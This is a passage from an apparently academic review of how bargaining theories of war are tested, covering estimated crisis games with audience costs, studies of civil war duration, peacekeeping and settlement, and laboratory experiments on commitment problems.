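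The calculation works backward from the last move. Fighting and backing down are both worth −1 to the challenger, so it fights half the time. The target therefore expects 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0 from resisting. Conceding is also worth 0, so the target resists half the time. A challenge is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 to the challenger, so it challenges 62 per cent of the time.

If the audience cost is 2, the challenger fights 73 per cent of the time when it meets resistance. The target expects this and resists only 28 per cent of the time, which raises the chance of a challenge to 74 per cent. Multiplying these probabilities along each path gives the chance of each outcome. The last column shows an invented record of 20 cases.

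| Outcome | Audience cost 1 | Audience cost 2 | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No challenge | 38% | 26% | 5 |
| Target concedes | 31% | 53% | 11 |
| Challenger backs down | 16% | 6% | 1 |
| War | 16% | 15% | 3 |

To compare the two audience costs, a researcher multiplies the probabilities of all 20 observed outcomes under each one. The product, called the likelihood, is about 19 times higher with an audience cost of 2, so that value fits the record much better. A computer can repeat the calculation for many possible payoffs and keep the ones with the highest likelihood. In a real study, the payoffs would also depend on measured conditions such as military strength.

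Doubling the audience cost hardly changes the chance of war in this example, but it makes the challenger far more likely to get the prize. A regression with war as the only outcome would show almost no effect of audience costs.

The target in this example learns nothing from the challenge, because the hidden influences on the challenger are new at each step. In 2003 Jeffrey Lewis and Kenneth Schultz published an estimator for a crisis game that is closer to the bargaining model. The challenger in their game has private information that lasts, so the target can learn about the challenger's resolve from the challenge. When Schultz and Lewis (2005) answered a critique of the estimator by Jonathan Wand, they were still applying it to actual data. Esarey, Mukherjee and Moore (2008), in *Strategic interaction and interstate crises*, developed another method that includes private information and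 learning over time.

### When the same payoffs allow different outcomes

Games in which one side learns from the other's actions often have more than one equilibrium, and Jo showed in 2011 that Lewis and Schultz's game does too. Suppose half of all possible challengers are bluffers, who would back down if resisted but gain 0.1 at home just by making a challenge. The other half are fighters, who would go to war if resisted because backing down would be far worse for them, although war is worth −2 to them and staying quiet is worth 0. The target gets 2 if it keeps the prize peacefully, 0 if it concedes and −4 in a war.

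In one equilibrium, everybody challenges. Resisting would give the target 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1 on average, so it concedes, which makes challenging worthwhile for everybody. In another, the target always resists. Fighters therefore stay quiet and only bluffers challenge, so the target is right to resist.

The same payoffs can therefore mean that every challenge succeeds or that every challenge fails. A researcher who observes a successful challenge can't say how likely it was without knowing which equilibrium the two states were in.

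In *Estimating signaling games in international relations* (2019), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tested the usual methods on simulated data from this kind of game. The methods often failed to recover the true payoffs, however large the sample. They could fail even when the true payoffs allowed only one equilibrium, because estimation also involves trying other payoffs, some of which allow several equilibria.

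Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco propose three estimators that perform better than the older methods. Applied to economic sanctions, the new estimators show that leaders with low or high audience costs threaten sanctions more often than leaders in between, a pattern the older methods don't detect. One plausible reason is that leaders with low audience costs lose little by backing down from a bluff, while those with high audience costs make threats that others believe.

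Their earlier article, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), shows one way to estimate a model that has several equilibria. Of all the combinations of payoffs and choice probabilities that form an equilibrium, the method finds the one that makes the observed record most likely. In the example of bluffers and fighters, a record full of concessions would point to the equilibrium in which every challenge succeeds. The method assumes that each pair of states stayed in one equilibrium throughout the period, which is a strong assumption when governments change.

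### What the estimates imply about audience costs

The 2018 article covers 179 pairs of states over 180 months, starting in 1993. Each month, each state in a pair chooses between peace, a threat or other crisis-level action, and an attack. A state incurs an audience cost if it reduces its hostility while its opponent keeps the dispute going. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimate it separately for each country instead of assuming that democracies have higher audience costs.

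They then calculate what would happen in each pair if one country's audience costs rose, counting every pair twice, once from each side.

| Effect of raising a country's audience costs | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| It starts more disputes | 81% |
| It backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
| The pair is at peace more of the time | 65% |

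Higher audience costs make a country bolder because its opponents expect it to stand firm. The same expectation makes opponents more cautious, and in most pairs of countries the caution has the larger effect. Raising both countries' audience costs together makes peace more likely in 80 per cent of pairs. Israel and Lebanon are an exception. Higher audience costs for Lebanon would lead both sides to start fewer disputes, but the disputes would last three to four months longer, so there would be less peace overall.

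These percentages describe how the fitted game behaves. They don't count what happened after audience costs actually rose.

Democracies have higher audience costs on average, but the correlation with a standard democracy score is only 0.18 in magnitude. Having a rival reduces a democracy's audience costs, perhaps because voters give leaders more freedom when the country faces a serious enemy. South Korea's audience costs, for instance, are similar to North Korea's. The weak correlation may help explain why Schultz and his critics disagree about whether democracies make more credible threats.

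The study supports the idea that a penalty for backing down can make threats believable. It provides much less evidence about whether private information causes wars. In its model, the two states can't make offers, and both know each other's audience costs. They are uncertain only about a random influence that changes each month, so neither has lasting private information for the other to discover.

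Another selection effect arises because the sample includes only pairs with at least one recorded dispute. It therefore omits any pairs that audience costs kept at peace throughout the period.

### An estimated bargaining model

*A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (Kenkel and Ramsay 2016) uses 2,295 disputes between 1816 and 2001 to estimate a game much closer to Fearon's. In this game, one side makes an offer without knowing exactly how costly the other finds fighting. If war comes, each side decides how much effort to put in.

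Estimated uncertainty is higher in disputes involving major powers and between states with similar preferences, and lower between rivals and between states that have long been at peace. The model draws the hidden costs of war from an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are always equal. A finding that states are more uncertain about each other's costs therefore also implies that those costs are higher on average, so the estimates can't separate the effect of private information from that of higher costs.

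In this version, Kenkel and Ramsay found no discernible effect of economic or political characteristics on states' ability and willingness to fight. The published successor, *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), reports that demographic and economic characteristics matter most for military effectiveness and that regime type matters less. Kenkel and Ramsay also estimate audience costs in the newer model, and they emphasize that allies may leave the fighting to each other, so a coalition can be weaker than the sum of its members. The change in results suggests that they can depend heavily on the details of the model.

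Researchers can also use an estimated game to simulate events that never happened. The 2025 article does this to examine whether earlier American involvement in the two world wars would have made a substantial difference, given that America's allies might have reduced their own efforts in response. Ruggiero, in a Princeton working paper, extends structural estimation to decisions to start or join wars, using disputes from 1816 to 2014.

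### How much a good fit can show

Canen and Ramsay (2023), in *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, argue that structural estimation lets researchers compare rival theories and apply their estimates to new situations. They also stress that an estimate has meaning only within the model that defines it. If the model wrongly assumes that a leader considered the public's reaction, researchers will still get an estimate of that leader's audience cost.

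By choosing the payoffs freely, a researcher can make the three-step crisis game above match any frequencies of its four outcomes exactly. The researcher sets the challenger's value for war to match how often it fights, then works backwards through the other choices. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence for the game unless the payoffs have to depend on measured conditions in the same way across many disputes, or the game also predicts the outcomes of disputes that the researcher didn't use to fit it.

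The random element in the choices gives the researcher further freedom. Many of these models use some version of quantal response equilibrium, in which players tend to choose better options but don't always, and each player allows for this in the others. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that without further assumptions quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any game written as a table of strategies and payoffs.

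Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out that the standard assumption, that the random influences are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, does yield testable predictions. For example, players should choose options with higher average payoffs more often than options with lower ones. This is easy to check in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. With crisis data, a researcher who sees states fight more often than expected can simply conclude that they valued war more highly.

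What the randomness represents also matters. Signorino (2003) lists three possibilities: private information, mistakes by the decision-makers, and conditions that the researcher measured badly. If two of these imply the same probability for every outcome, no amount of data on outcomes can show which is right. A 50 per cent chance of attack might mean that half of all attackers secretly expect to lose little by fighting, or that leaders who expect the same losses choose erratically. Debs and Monteiro disagree with Lake over much the same question about the Iraq war, and a model that fits crisis data well could be consistent with either side.

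## Statistical studies of how long civil wars last and why they resume

Civil wars leave a better record of broken deals than crises between states do, because governments and rebels often sign a peace agreement and later go back to fighting. Data on crises between states seldom show whether the two sides reached a deal and then broke it. *Why Peace Endures* (Caplan 2017) reports that 59 of the 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013 relapsed at least once after making peace. A commitment problem should lead to broken agreements, but an agreement may also break because one side signed it only to gain time.

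### Why disarming is dangerous

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. The political scientist Barbara Walter argues that civil wars are harder to settle because rebels who rejoin a country have to disband, whereas states that stop fighting keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders.

Suppose rebels have a 0.4 chance of winning control of a country worth 1, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.3 to the rebels and 0.5 to the government, so both would prefer any deal that gives the rebels between 0.3 and 0.5. But once the rebels have disbanded, the government could take everything back and kill them. If they count that as a loss of 1, they should accept a promised share of 0.4 only if they are about 93 per cent sure that the government will keep its word. Even if they were promised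 0.5, they would need to be about 87 per cent sure.

Here the agreement itself shifts power, much as giving up its islands would have weakened Finland in 1939. Disarming in small steps doesn't solve the problem, because at some point one side can no longer defend itself, and the other only has to wait until then. *Civil War Termination*, a paper on Fearon's website, adds that some of what rebels fight for, such as redistribution, is hard to monitor, so a government can quietly break its promise to provide it.

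In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) doubts that full disarmament is necessary, since rebels could keep their guns and promise not to use them. Sudan's 1972 agreement came close to this by dividing the southern command of the national army equally between northerners and southerners, and it kept the peace for eleven years.

### Outside guarantees

A third country can make a government's promise believable by threatening to punish the government for breaking it. Walter (1997) tested this in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* by studying 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful only if it ended the war for at least five years. The guarantees in her study ranged from a public promise to intervene to a force of 10,000 soldiers or more.

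The two sides held serious negotiations in 17 of the wars, and in nearly all of these they drafted at least a ceasefire. All six negotiations with an outside guarantee led to a lasting settlement, compared with two of the eleven without one. Those two, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory well because neither side had an organized army of its own to disband.

Outside powers may offer guarantees only when peace is likely anyway. Walter's comparison of the 17 negotiations partly avoids this selection effect because it leaves out wars in which nobody wanted to talk. Within that group, longer or deadlier wars were no more likely to end in a settlement, though a military stalemate did help. Outsiders may still have chosen the most promising negotiations.

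Her evidence from the talks is more persuasive on this point. The parties usually settled political and economic questions first and struggled longest over security. During the war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather his side control the army and his opponents hold every seat in parliament than the reverse. His movement signed the peace agreement only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops. These records are more direct evidence of a commitment problem than any of the statistics, because they show what the parties feared would happen after they signed.

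Some of Walter's classifications are debatable. She treats Chad's 1979 agreement as a settlement without a guarantee, but it included a promise of African peacekeepers, who failed to arrive on time. She counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although most accounts date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. If both cases were reclassified, five of seven negotiations with guarantees would have succeeded, against two of ten without. The difference would still be large, but it would no longer support her claim that guarantees always worked.

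Wars of secession are a bigger problem for the theory. If disarmament is the main obstacle, these wars should be easier to settle, because each side could keep its army behind a new border. Only one of the seven separatist wars in Walter's data ended in a settlement, and that one kept the country together. She suggests that governments refuse to give up territory because doing so would make them look weak to other enemies. Her explanation is plausible, but it means that something other than disarmament prevented peace in those wars.

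Walter later extended her data to 1992. In *Committing to Peace* (2002), she argues that the parties need a guaranteed share of power in the first postwar government as well as protection while they disarm. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether guarantees have to be forceful. One of Walter's own cases, Nicaragua in 1989, gives some reason to doubt that they do. The outside force there consisted of 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, who could hardly have stopped a determined army. The government side also kept command of the army after losing the election, which may have reassured it more than any foreign troops could.

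### Why some civil wars last for decades

Fearon's study covers 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. A quarter lasted two years or less, and another quarter lasted at least twelve. He sorted the wars by length, looked for features common among the short wars or among the long ones, and then estimated how long a war with each feature would typically last.

| Feature of the war | Estimated median length |
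| --- | --- |
| Began as a coup or popular revolution | 2.5 years |
| Took place in Eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union | 2.5 years |
| Rebel area separated from the capital by sea or foreign territory | 5.3 years |
| None of these features | 7.7 years |
| Rebels funded by contraband such as diamonds or cocaine | 19.8 years |
| "Sons of the soil" conflict | 23.9 years |

In a sons of the soil conflict, an ethnic minority on a country's periphery fights settlers from the dominant group over land, or the state over local fuel and minerals. Most of these wars were in Asia. The estimates for the last two groups in the table are rough because they rest on 17 and 21 wars, but the wars in both groups clearly lasted longer than the rest. After controlling for the features in the table, Fearon found no clear effect of ethnic diversity, income, democracy or the yearly death toll on how long wars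 lasted.

Like Powell, he doubts that private information can explain a war that looks the same year after year. He instead explains such wars by changes in a government's strength, caused for instance by an economic crisis or a power struggle in the capital. A weak government would gladly promise a region autonomy to avoid a war, but the rebels know that the weakness is temporary and that the government could take the autonomy back once it is strong again.

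Suppose a region yields 1 a year and the government has promised the rebels 0.3 of it. The government can take their share while it is strong, but the rebels will then go to war the next time it is weak. That war would leave the government 4 worse off than if it had kept its promise. If the government has a one in ten chance of becoming weak each year, it can expect to collect the extra revenue for about ten years. That is worth 3, less than the 4 it would lose in the war, so it should keep its promise. If the chance is one in twenty, the extra revenue is worth 6, so the rebels have no reason to trust the government and should fight while they can. A government's promise is therefore harder to believe when it expects to stay strong for a long time.

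Contraband can make the problem worse. Suppose the rebels earn so much from diamonds during a war that they will accept no less than 0.45 of the region's revenue. Even if the government has a one in ten chance of being weak each year, it would now gain 4.5 by breaking its promise, so the deal fails. Fearon explains sons of the soil conflicts in a similar way. When many farmers in the majority group want land, both sides expect the government to come under pressure to let settlers back in.

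The model accounts for most of the patterns in the table, but this is a weak test because Fearon already knew the patterns when he built it. He acknowledges that he should have set aside a third or half of the wars to check his results on. He also has no measure of how government strength rose and fell, or of what rebels expected, and he calls the role of commitment problems a "theoretical conjecture". Some of the long wars have simpler explanations. Fearon notes that sons of the soil rebellions tend to be small, so a government may not think them worth defeating completely.

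### Parties that can block a deal

Many civil wars have more than two sides. David Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, argues that wars last longer when more parties have to approve a settlement, because fewer deals are acceptable to all of them and each party has more opponents to be uncertain about. Alliances can also change, and a party may hold out for better terms. Adding parties makes agreement less likely even if none of them acts strategically. If each party independently has a 70 per cent chance of accepting a draft agreement, two parties will both accept it 49 per cent of the time, but four will all accept it only 24 per cent of the time.

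Cunningham tested the argument on monthly data covering the parties to civil wars since the Second World War. His later book, *Barriers to Peace in Civil War* (2011), reports that wars lasted substantially longer when more parties could block a deal. He found that a war with four such parties was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two.

He contrasts Burundi, where negotiations lasted a decade, with Rwanda, where two sides learned from the fighting what they could demand and signed an agreement fairly quickly. But the Rwandan agreement of 1993 collapsed the next year, when extremists on the government's side carried out a genocide and the war resumed. Having fewer parties may make a deal easier to reach but no easier to keep.

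Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham's *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013) finds a similar problem within self-determination movements. Divided movements were much more likely to end up in a civil war, and she argues that researchers have understood these disputes poorly because they treated each movement as a single actor.

Foreign governments can add to the number of parties in a civil war. In *Blocking Resolution* (2010), David Cunningham finds that foreign states make civil wars substantially longer when they intervene with goals of their own, and that these interventions may account for much of the link between intervention and long wars. A working paper by Han, using data from 1975 to 2017, finds that wars are also less likely to end when more pairs of foreign states back opposite sides, especially if those states are already rivals.

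These results support the idea that wars last longer when bargaining is difficult, but they don't show that commitment problems in particular are the reason. Each additional party makes it harder to find terms everyone accepts, to judge everyone's resolve and to be sure that everyone will comply, so we can't tell from the number of parties which of these difficulties kept a war going.

### Does peacekeeping prevent another war?

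Whether peace lasts after a ceasefire depends less on finding a deal, since the fighting has already stopped. Virginia Page Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, examined 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars. War resumed in 42 per cent of the cases without peacekeepers and 39 per cent of those with them, so at first sight peacekeepers made almost no difference.

Peacekeepers usually go where peace is fragile. After the Cold War, the UN sent them to only two of the 16 wars that had ended in victory. Among wars that ended without a clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of the 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and 8 of the 23 with them.

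Fortna then adjusted for other differences between the cases, including the number of deaths, the length of the war and the country's level of development. After 1989, the risk of renewed war at any given time was almost 70 per cent lower while peacekeepers were present. The reduction was 84 per cent when the estimate also attributed to them peace that lasted after they left. For the whole period since the Second World War, the reduction was about 30 per cent while they were present, which could easily be due to chance.

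The adjustment works only for differences that Fortna could measure. Most peacekeepers need the consent of both sides, and leaders who consent may want peace more than those who refuse. If so, part of the apparent benefit of peacekeeping would come from the leaders' wishes. Her data for the period after the Cold War also include only about 50 cases, which is few for an analysis with so many variables.

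It is not clear that peacekeeping works by enforcing promises. Walter concluded that only peacekeepers backed by a promise of force could help. But in Fortna's data for the period after 1989, small groups of unarmed observers were associated with an 81 per cent lower risk of war, compared with 43 per cent for forces with a mandate to impose peace. The comparison is uncertain because there were only seven observer missions, and enforcement missions may have faced more dangerous situations. Observers can't physically protect anybody, but they may help by telling each side that the other is complying, which would make peacekeeping partly a solution to an information problem. They may also deter cheating by reporting it to foreign donors.

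Counting peacekeeping missions hides much of the variety among them. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016), in *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and the duration of post-civil conflict peace*, use bargaining theory to argue that the number and type of personnel should affect how long peace lasts. Comparing armed troops with observers is a better test of the commitment explanation than comparing peacekeeping with no peacekeeping, because only troops can credibly threaten to use force.

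### Sharing power and holding elections

An agreement can also protect former rebels by giving them some power. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Peace was more likely to last when the agreement shared out more of four things: political office, territory, command of the armed forces, and economic resources.

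Sharing military command fits the commitment explanation best, because it limits the power shift that disarmament would cause. Promised cabinet seats offer less protection, since a government that still controls the army can take them away. Selection is a problem here too, because enemies who already trust each other may be more willing to write detailed agreements and might have kept the peace under vaguer ones.

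Aila Matanock's *Electing Peace* (2017) examines agreements that let former rebels compete in elections as political parties. Zimbabwe's 1979 agreement already had such terms, but they became much more common after the Cold War, when almost half of peace agreements included them. She finds that peace was more likely to last when an agreement had these terms. She argues that elections give foreign governments and organizations regular occasions to check whether each side has kept its promises and to withhold aid if it hasn't, which would let them enforce an agreement without sending troops.

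Lake and Wan (2025) credit Walter, Fortna and Matanock with important work on how civil wars end and how to stop them from recurring. But an obvious alternative explanation for Matanock's results is that rebels who expect to win votes have less reason to go back to war. Measuring their expected vote share would help test this, because if foreign enforcement is what matters, elections should protect the peace even where the former rebels expect to lose.

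### Does victory bring a more lasting peace?

As in wars between states, a complete victory removes the winner's need to trust the loser. Some scholars have therefore argued that the best way to prevent another civil war is to let one side win.

Fortna's results partly support this. Over the whole period, victory reduced the estimated risk of renewed war by well over 80 per cent in most versions of her analysis. In the post-Cold War years, war still resumed less often after victories (4 of 16) than after wars that nobody clearly won (16 of 39), but the estimated effect of victory was no longer statistically significant.

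Part of victory's apparent advantage may come from her definition of renewed war, which counts only another war between the same parties. A rebel group that no longer exists can't start one. If the victory provokes a new group to rebel, the country is at war again, but the original peace still counts as a success. The definition is reasonable for testing whether peacekeepers keep two enemies apart, but less suitable for deciding whether victory makes a country peaceful.

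Hartzell reviews the evidence in *Bargaining Theory, Civil War Outcomes, and War Recurrence* and finds that a growing number of tests cast doubt on the claim that victory is the best protection against another war. She also argues that a theory of war between states has limits when applied to civil wars. One likely reason is that the losers of a civil war usually have to live under the winners, who may govern them badly once nobody can resist. This could create new rebels, which the basic model doesn't include.

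Even if victory does bring a longer peace, that would be poor evidence for a commitment problem. The losers might stay quiet because they have learned that they are weak, or because they have no weapons left.

### Poverty, weak states and loot

Blattman and Miguel (2009), in *Civil War*, report that low incomes, slow economic growth and terrain that suits guerrillas are most reliably linked to civil war. Fearon and Laitin (2003) argue that poverty matters because poor states have weak police and armies, so even a small rebel group can survive. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009), in *It Takes Two*, similarly expect wars to last longest where rebels are too weak to win concessions but can hide in remote areas. They expect strong rebels to fight shorter wars and win concessions, and their data support many of these predictions. *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict*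 also emphasizes how location and terrain affect a war's length.

These accounts explain how rebels can keep fighting, but not why the two sides fail to settle a war that hurts both. They are alternatives to the bargaining model only if no deal was acceptable to both sides. For example, a government might see no need to offer a few hundred guerrillas anything and put up with their occasional attacks.

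The bargaining model can also explain the effects of poverty and loot. Young men with no prospect of a job lose less by fighting, which narrows the bargaining range. In Fearon's data, rebels in poorer countries were more likely to live off contraband, and wars over land settlement and local resources were more common there. This may be why income seemed to matter until he controlled for those features. If so, testing poverty and commitment problems as rival explanations would be misleading, because poverty would be one cause of commitment problems.

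Diamonds show why it is hard to separate the explanations. They might prolong a war because they pay for ammunition, because commanders earn more in war than they could in peace, or because rebels would require more in a deal than the government can credibly promise. Fearon assumes that war always destroys enough that both sides would be better off dividing the region in some way, which rules out the second possibility in its strongest form. Observing that wars over diamonds last longer can't test this assumption.

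A strong outside guarantee might help show why rebels keep fighting. If they are holding out because they distrust the government, a guarantee should make them more willing to accept terms they have already called fair. If their commanders are holding out because they profit from the war, it should make little difference. To test this, researchers would need to know what each side was offered and why it refused, but most of their data record only who fought and for how long.

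## Laboratory experiments with human players

Data on civil wars rarely record what each side offered the other. In a laboratory experiment, players bargain through computers, so the researcher sees every offer. The researcher can also add or remove an obstacle to a deal. For example, pairs of players who can make binding agreements might fight less than pairs who can't. If their games are otherwise identical, the inability to make binding agreements caused the extra fighting.

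### A promise the computer can enforce

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Kai Quek (2017) had 70 Harvard students play a game based on Fearon's two main explanations for war. Players A and B bargain over a prize of 10 points, and each loses 2 points if they fight. In the first stage they are equally strong, so a war would give each 5 − 2 = 3 points. In the second stage A is stronger, so a war would give A 7 − 2 = 5 points and B 3 − 2 = 1.

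A begins by suggesting a division. B can go to war at once or let the game continue to the second stage, where A makes its final demand and B accepts or fights. In some rounds the computer holds A to its first suggestion, and in others A can change it. Players face a new opponent every round, so they can't build a reputation for honesty.

With enforcement, the players have no reason to fight, because each would get 3 from a war in the first stage and a 6–4 split gives both of them more. Without enforcement, A can demand 9 in the second stage, because war would then be worth only 3 − 2 = 1 to B. B should therefore fight in the first stage and take 3, even if A has just suggested an equal split.

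When both players knew the costs of war, the results were:

| | War predicted | War observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With enforcement | never | 17% of games |
| Without enforcement | always | 63% of games |

Across all the games, including those in which the costs were private, war broke out in 20 per cent of games with enforcement and 59 per cent of games without it. Declining players were right to be suspicious, because 93 per cent of the rising players who could change their demand broke their promise.

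This is strong evidence that commitment problems can cause fighting, but neither exact prediction was right. The prediction of certain war also depends on A making the final offer. If B made it instead, B could offer A the 5 that A would get from war in the second stage and keep the other 5, so B would have no reason to fight in the first stage. Powell's more general condition for war under any arrangement of offers requires a larger power shift than the one in this game.

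Some of the wars without enforcement may not have been preventive, because B could also fight in the second stage, after A had broken its promise. By then it was too late to prevent anything, so a player who fought then was probably angry or mistaken.

### Fighting without an obstacle

The 17 per cent of games that ended in war despite enforcement are also a problem for the model, because the players could have made a deal that nobody could break. Other bargaining experiments pose the same problem for the model. In one, 144 University of Virginia students bargained over $10, and a pair that failed to agree fought at a cost of $2 each. The first player's chance of winning was 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent, and both players knew it. In theory, no pair should have fought, and the first player's opening demand should have risen from $1 to $7 as their chance of winning rose.

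Players demanded more as their chance of winning rose, though the increase was less steep than predicted. About a quarter of the bargains ended in conflict, whether the players were closely matched or very unequal. This fits the model, in which power shifts the bargaining range without eliminating it, but it doesn't explain why any of the players fought.

Players may have refused offers they thought unfair, as people often do in bargaining experiments, or they may have made mistakes. A quantal response model, which allows for mistakes, predicted roughly the observed amount of conflict, except when the first player had an 80 per cent chance of winning.

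If people fight this often without any obstacle to a deal, the total amount of fighting in an experiment overstates how much fighting the obstacle caused. In Quek's games with known costs, the best estimate of the commitment problem's effect is the 46-percentage-point difference, not the total rate of 63 per cent.

### Why hiding the costs made no difference

Some of Quek's players knew their own cost of war but were told only that the other player's cost was equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. These players fought in 39 per cent of games, compared with 40 per cent when both costs were public. The experiment gave private information very little chance to affect how often players fought, so this result is weaker evidence against the private information account than it seems.

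Suppose there is enforcement and A's own cost is 2. A's possible demands are worth:

| A demands | Chance of war, as A sees it | Average value to A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 20% | 5.4 |
| 7 | 40% | 5.4 |
| 8 | 60% | 5.0 |

A does best by demanding 6 or 7 and accepting some risk of war, which is Powell's risk-return trade-off. Quek therefore predicted that private information would always create some risk. But only opponents whose cost is 0 or 1 create that risk, and every player's cost was actually 2. An opponent with a cost of 2 would get 3 from war, so it has no reason to refuse either demand.

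Without enforcement, the theory predicts that war is certain whether costs are public or private. With these numbers, the theory gives no reason to expect more war when costs are private, so Quek's null result does not count against it. A fair test would have to include players whose costs really were low.

The players also could not bluff or send costly signals, and they knew exactly how strong both sides were. Even a better-designed version of this game would therefore test only one kind of private information.

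### When a longer future causes conflict

People often cooperate more when they expect to meet again, because cheating now can hurt them later. When power is shifting, the bargaining model predicts that they will cooperate less, because a declining side has more to lose from a bad peace if it will last a long time.

Dustin Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested this with 72 students. In each period, player A proposes how to divide a prize worth 1, and player B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, they fight at a cost of 0.2 each, and the winner keeps every later prize. A's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 after that. After each period, the game continues at random, with a probability of 70 per cent in some sessions and 30 per cent in others.

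With the longer future, B can expect 2.13 from fighting at once. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole first prize, and B will then get only 0.24 in each later period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.56 to B, so B should refuse any first offer. With the shorter future, fighting is worth only 0.8, so B should accept a first offer of 0.73 or more.

At first the length of the future made no difference to how often players refused first offers. After each player had met all the others once, they started again and refused 63 per cent of first offers when the future was long and 51 per cent when it was short. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the predicted direction about 8 times in 100.

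The theory predicted no refusals when the future was short. Many of the refusals that did occur have a simple explanation, because A's average offer was only 0.63, less than B should have accepted. Among offers of at least 0.7, players refused 61 per cent when the future was long and 35 per cent when it was short. This difference is much clearer evidence for the commitment problem, but it appears most strongly in players who had plenty of practice.

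McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, found a similar pattern with a different cause. Pairs of UCLA students could split 100 points each round, but each student then lost 30 points, representing the expense of staying armed. Either player could instead insist on a coin toss, which destroyed 30 points in the first round. After that, the winner received all 100 points every round, and neither player lost points for staying armed.

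| Chance of another round | Average value of splitting | Average value of the toss | Players who chose the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Most players chose the option that paid more on average. But when the future was long, the toss, which represented conflict, paid both players more than splitting did, so conflict in this game wasn't wasteful. The game also had no shifts in power and no promises to break. The experiment is better evidence for Eisenhower's worry that permanent deterrence might cost more than war. Peace costs so much here because the players can't agree to disarm, which is an assumption built into the game.

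Making the future worth more can also encourage peace. Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, had 296 students in China play a game in which two rivals meet 21 times. One rival's strength rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other's falls from 0.8 to 0.2. At each meeting they share a prize equally unless at least one challenges the other. A challenge destroys a tenth of the prize, costs the challenger another 1 per cent of the prize, and divides the rest according to strength.

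If players care only about their own earnings, conflict should occur in 76 per cent of periods, whether the prize shrinks, stays the same or grows over time. The actual rate was 74 per cent with a shrinking prize, 68 per cent with a constant one and 58 per cent with a growing one. In the first eight periods, when the declining player was clearly stronger, it challenged 78 per cent of the time if the prize was shrinking but only 55 per cent if it was growing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that players dislike causing conflict and expect their rival to repay them later for how they behave now. With a growing prize, the stronger player gains little by challenging early and may face retaliation when the prize is larger.

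The results differ from Tingley's because a fight has different consequences. In his game, the winner never has to bargain with the loser again. In the newer game, the rivals meet again in the next period, and their strengths change exactly as they would have without a fight. Fighting can't stop a player's decline, but it can give the rival a reason to retaliate. Whether leaders will fight therefore depends on both how far ahead they look and whether they think a war would remove the threat.

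The game is also a poor test of why bargaining fails, because players can't make offers. In the first period, if the stronger player challenges, it gets 71 per cent of the prize and the weaker player gets 18 per cent. Both would do better with a peaceful 75–25 split, but the rules allow only an equal split.

### Looking ahead under stress

Preventive war requires foresight. A player who thinks only about the first period of Tingley's game would accept a generous offer and regret it later. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (Renshon, Lee and Tingley, 2017) studied how emotion affects this reasoning, and measured changes in how well players' skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal.

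Players refused offers when they expected the other side's power to grow, as the theory predicts. But emotional arousal interfered with their ability to think ahead and work backwards to the best current choice. Renshon and colleagues conclude that aroused people may be less prone to commitment problems. A second experiment imitated the way institutions can make promises credible, and this helped.

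So a leader who reasons less well is not always more likely to start a war. It is uncertain whether the same is true of governments. Skin conductance measures how aroused people are, but not whether they are afraid, angry or excited. Leffler describes American officials after 11 September as frightened and angry, yet they became more concerned about future threats. Months of fear may affect judgement differently from a brief reaction to an offer on a screen.

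### Groups in place of individuals

In all these experiments, one person stands in for a state. *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) compared individuals with teams of five who voted without discussing their choice. In the game, a coin toss makes the first side strong or weak, and only that side sees the result. It can then concede or escalate. If it escalates, the second side can back down or fight, and it wins a fight only if the first side is weak.

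In one version, a side that concedes or backs down loses 10, a side that is defeated in a fight loses 15, and the other side gains the same amount. In the standard equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, a weak first side bluffs one time in five and the second side fights four times in five. The prediction is the same for teams and individuals.

Some teams decided by majority vote, while in others a single vote to escalate was enough. If each of five members has a 20 per cent chance of voting to escalate, the team will escalate about 6 per cent of the time under majority rule and 67 per cent of the time when one vote is enough. But members of weak teams voted to escalate less often when one vote was enough than they did under majority rule.

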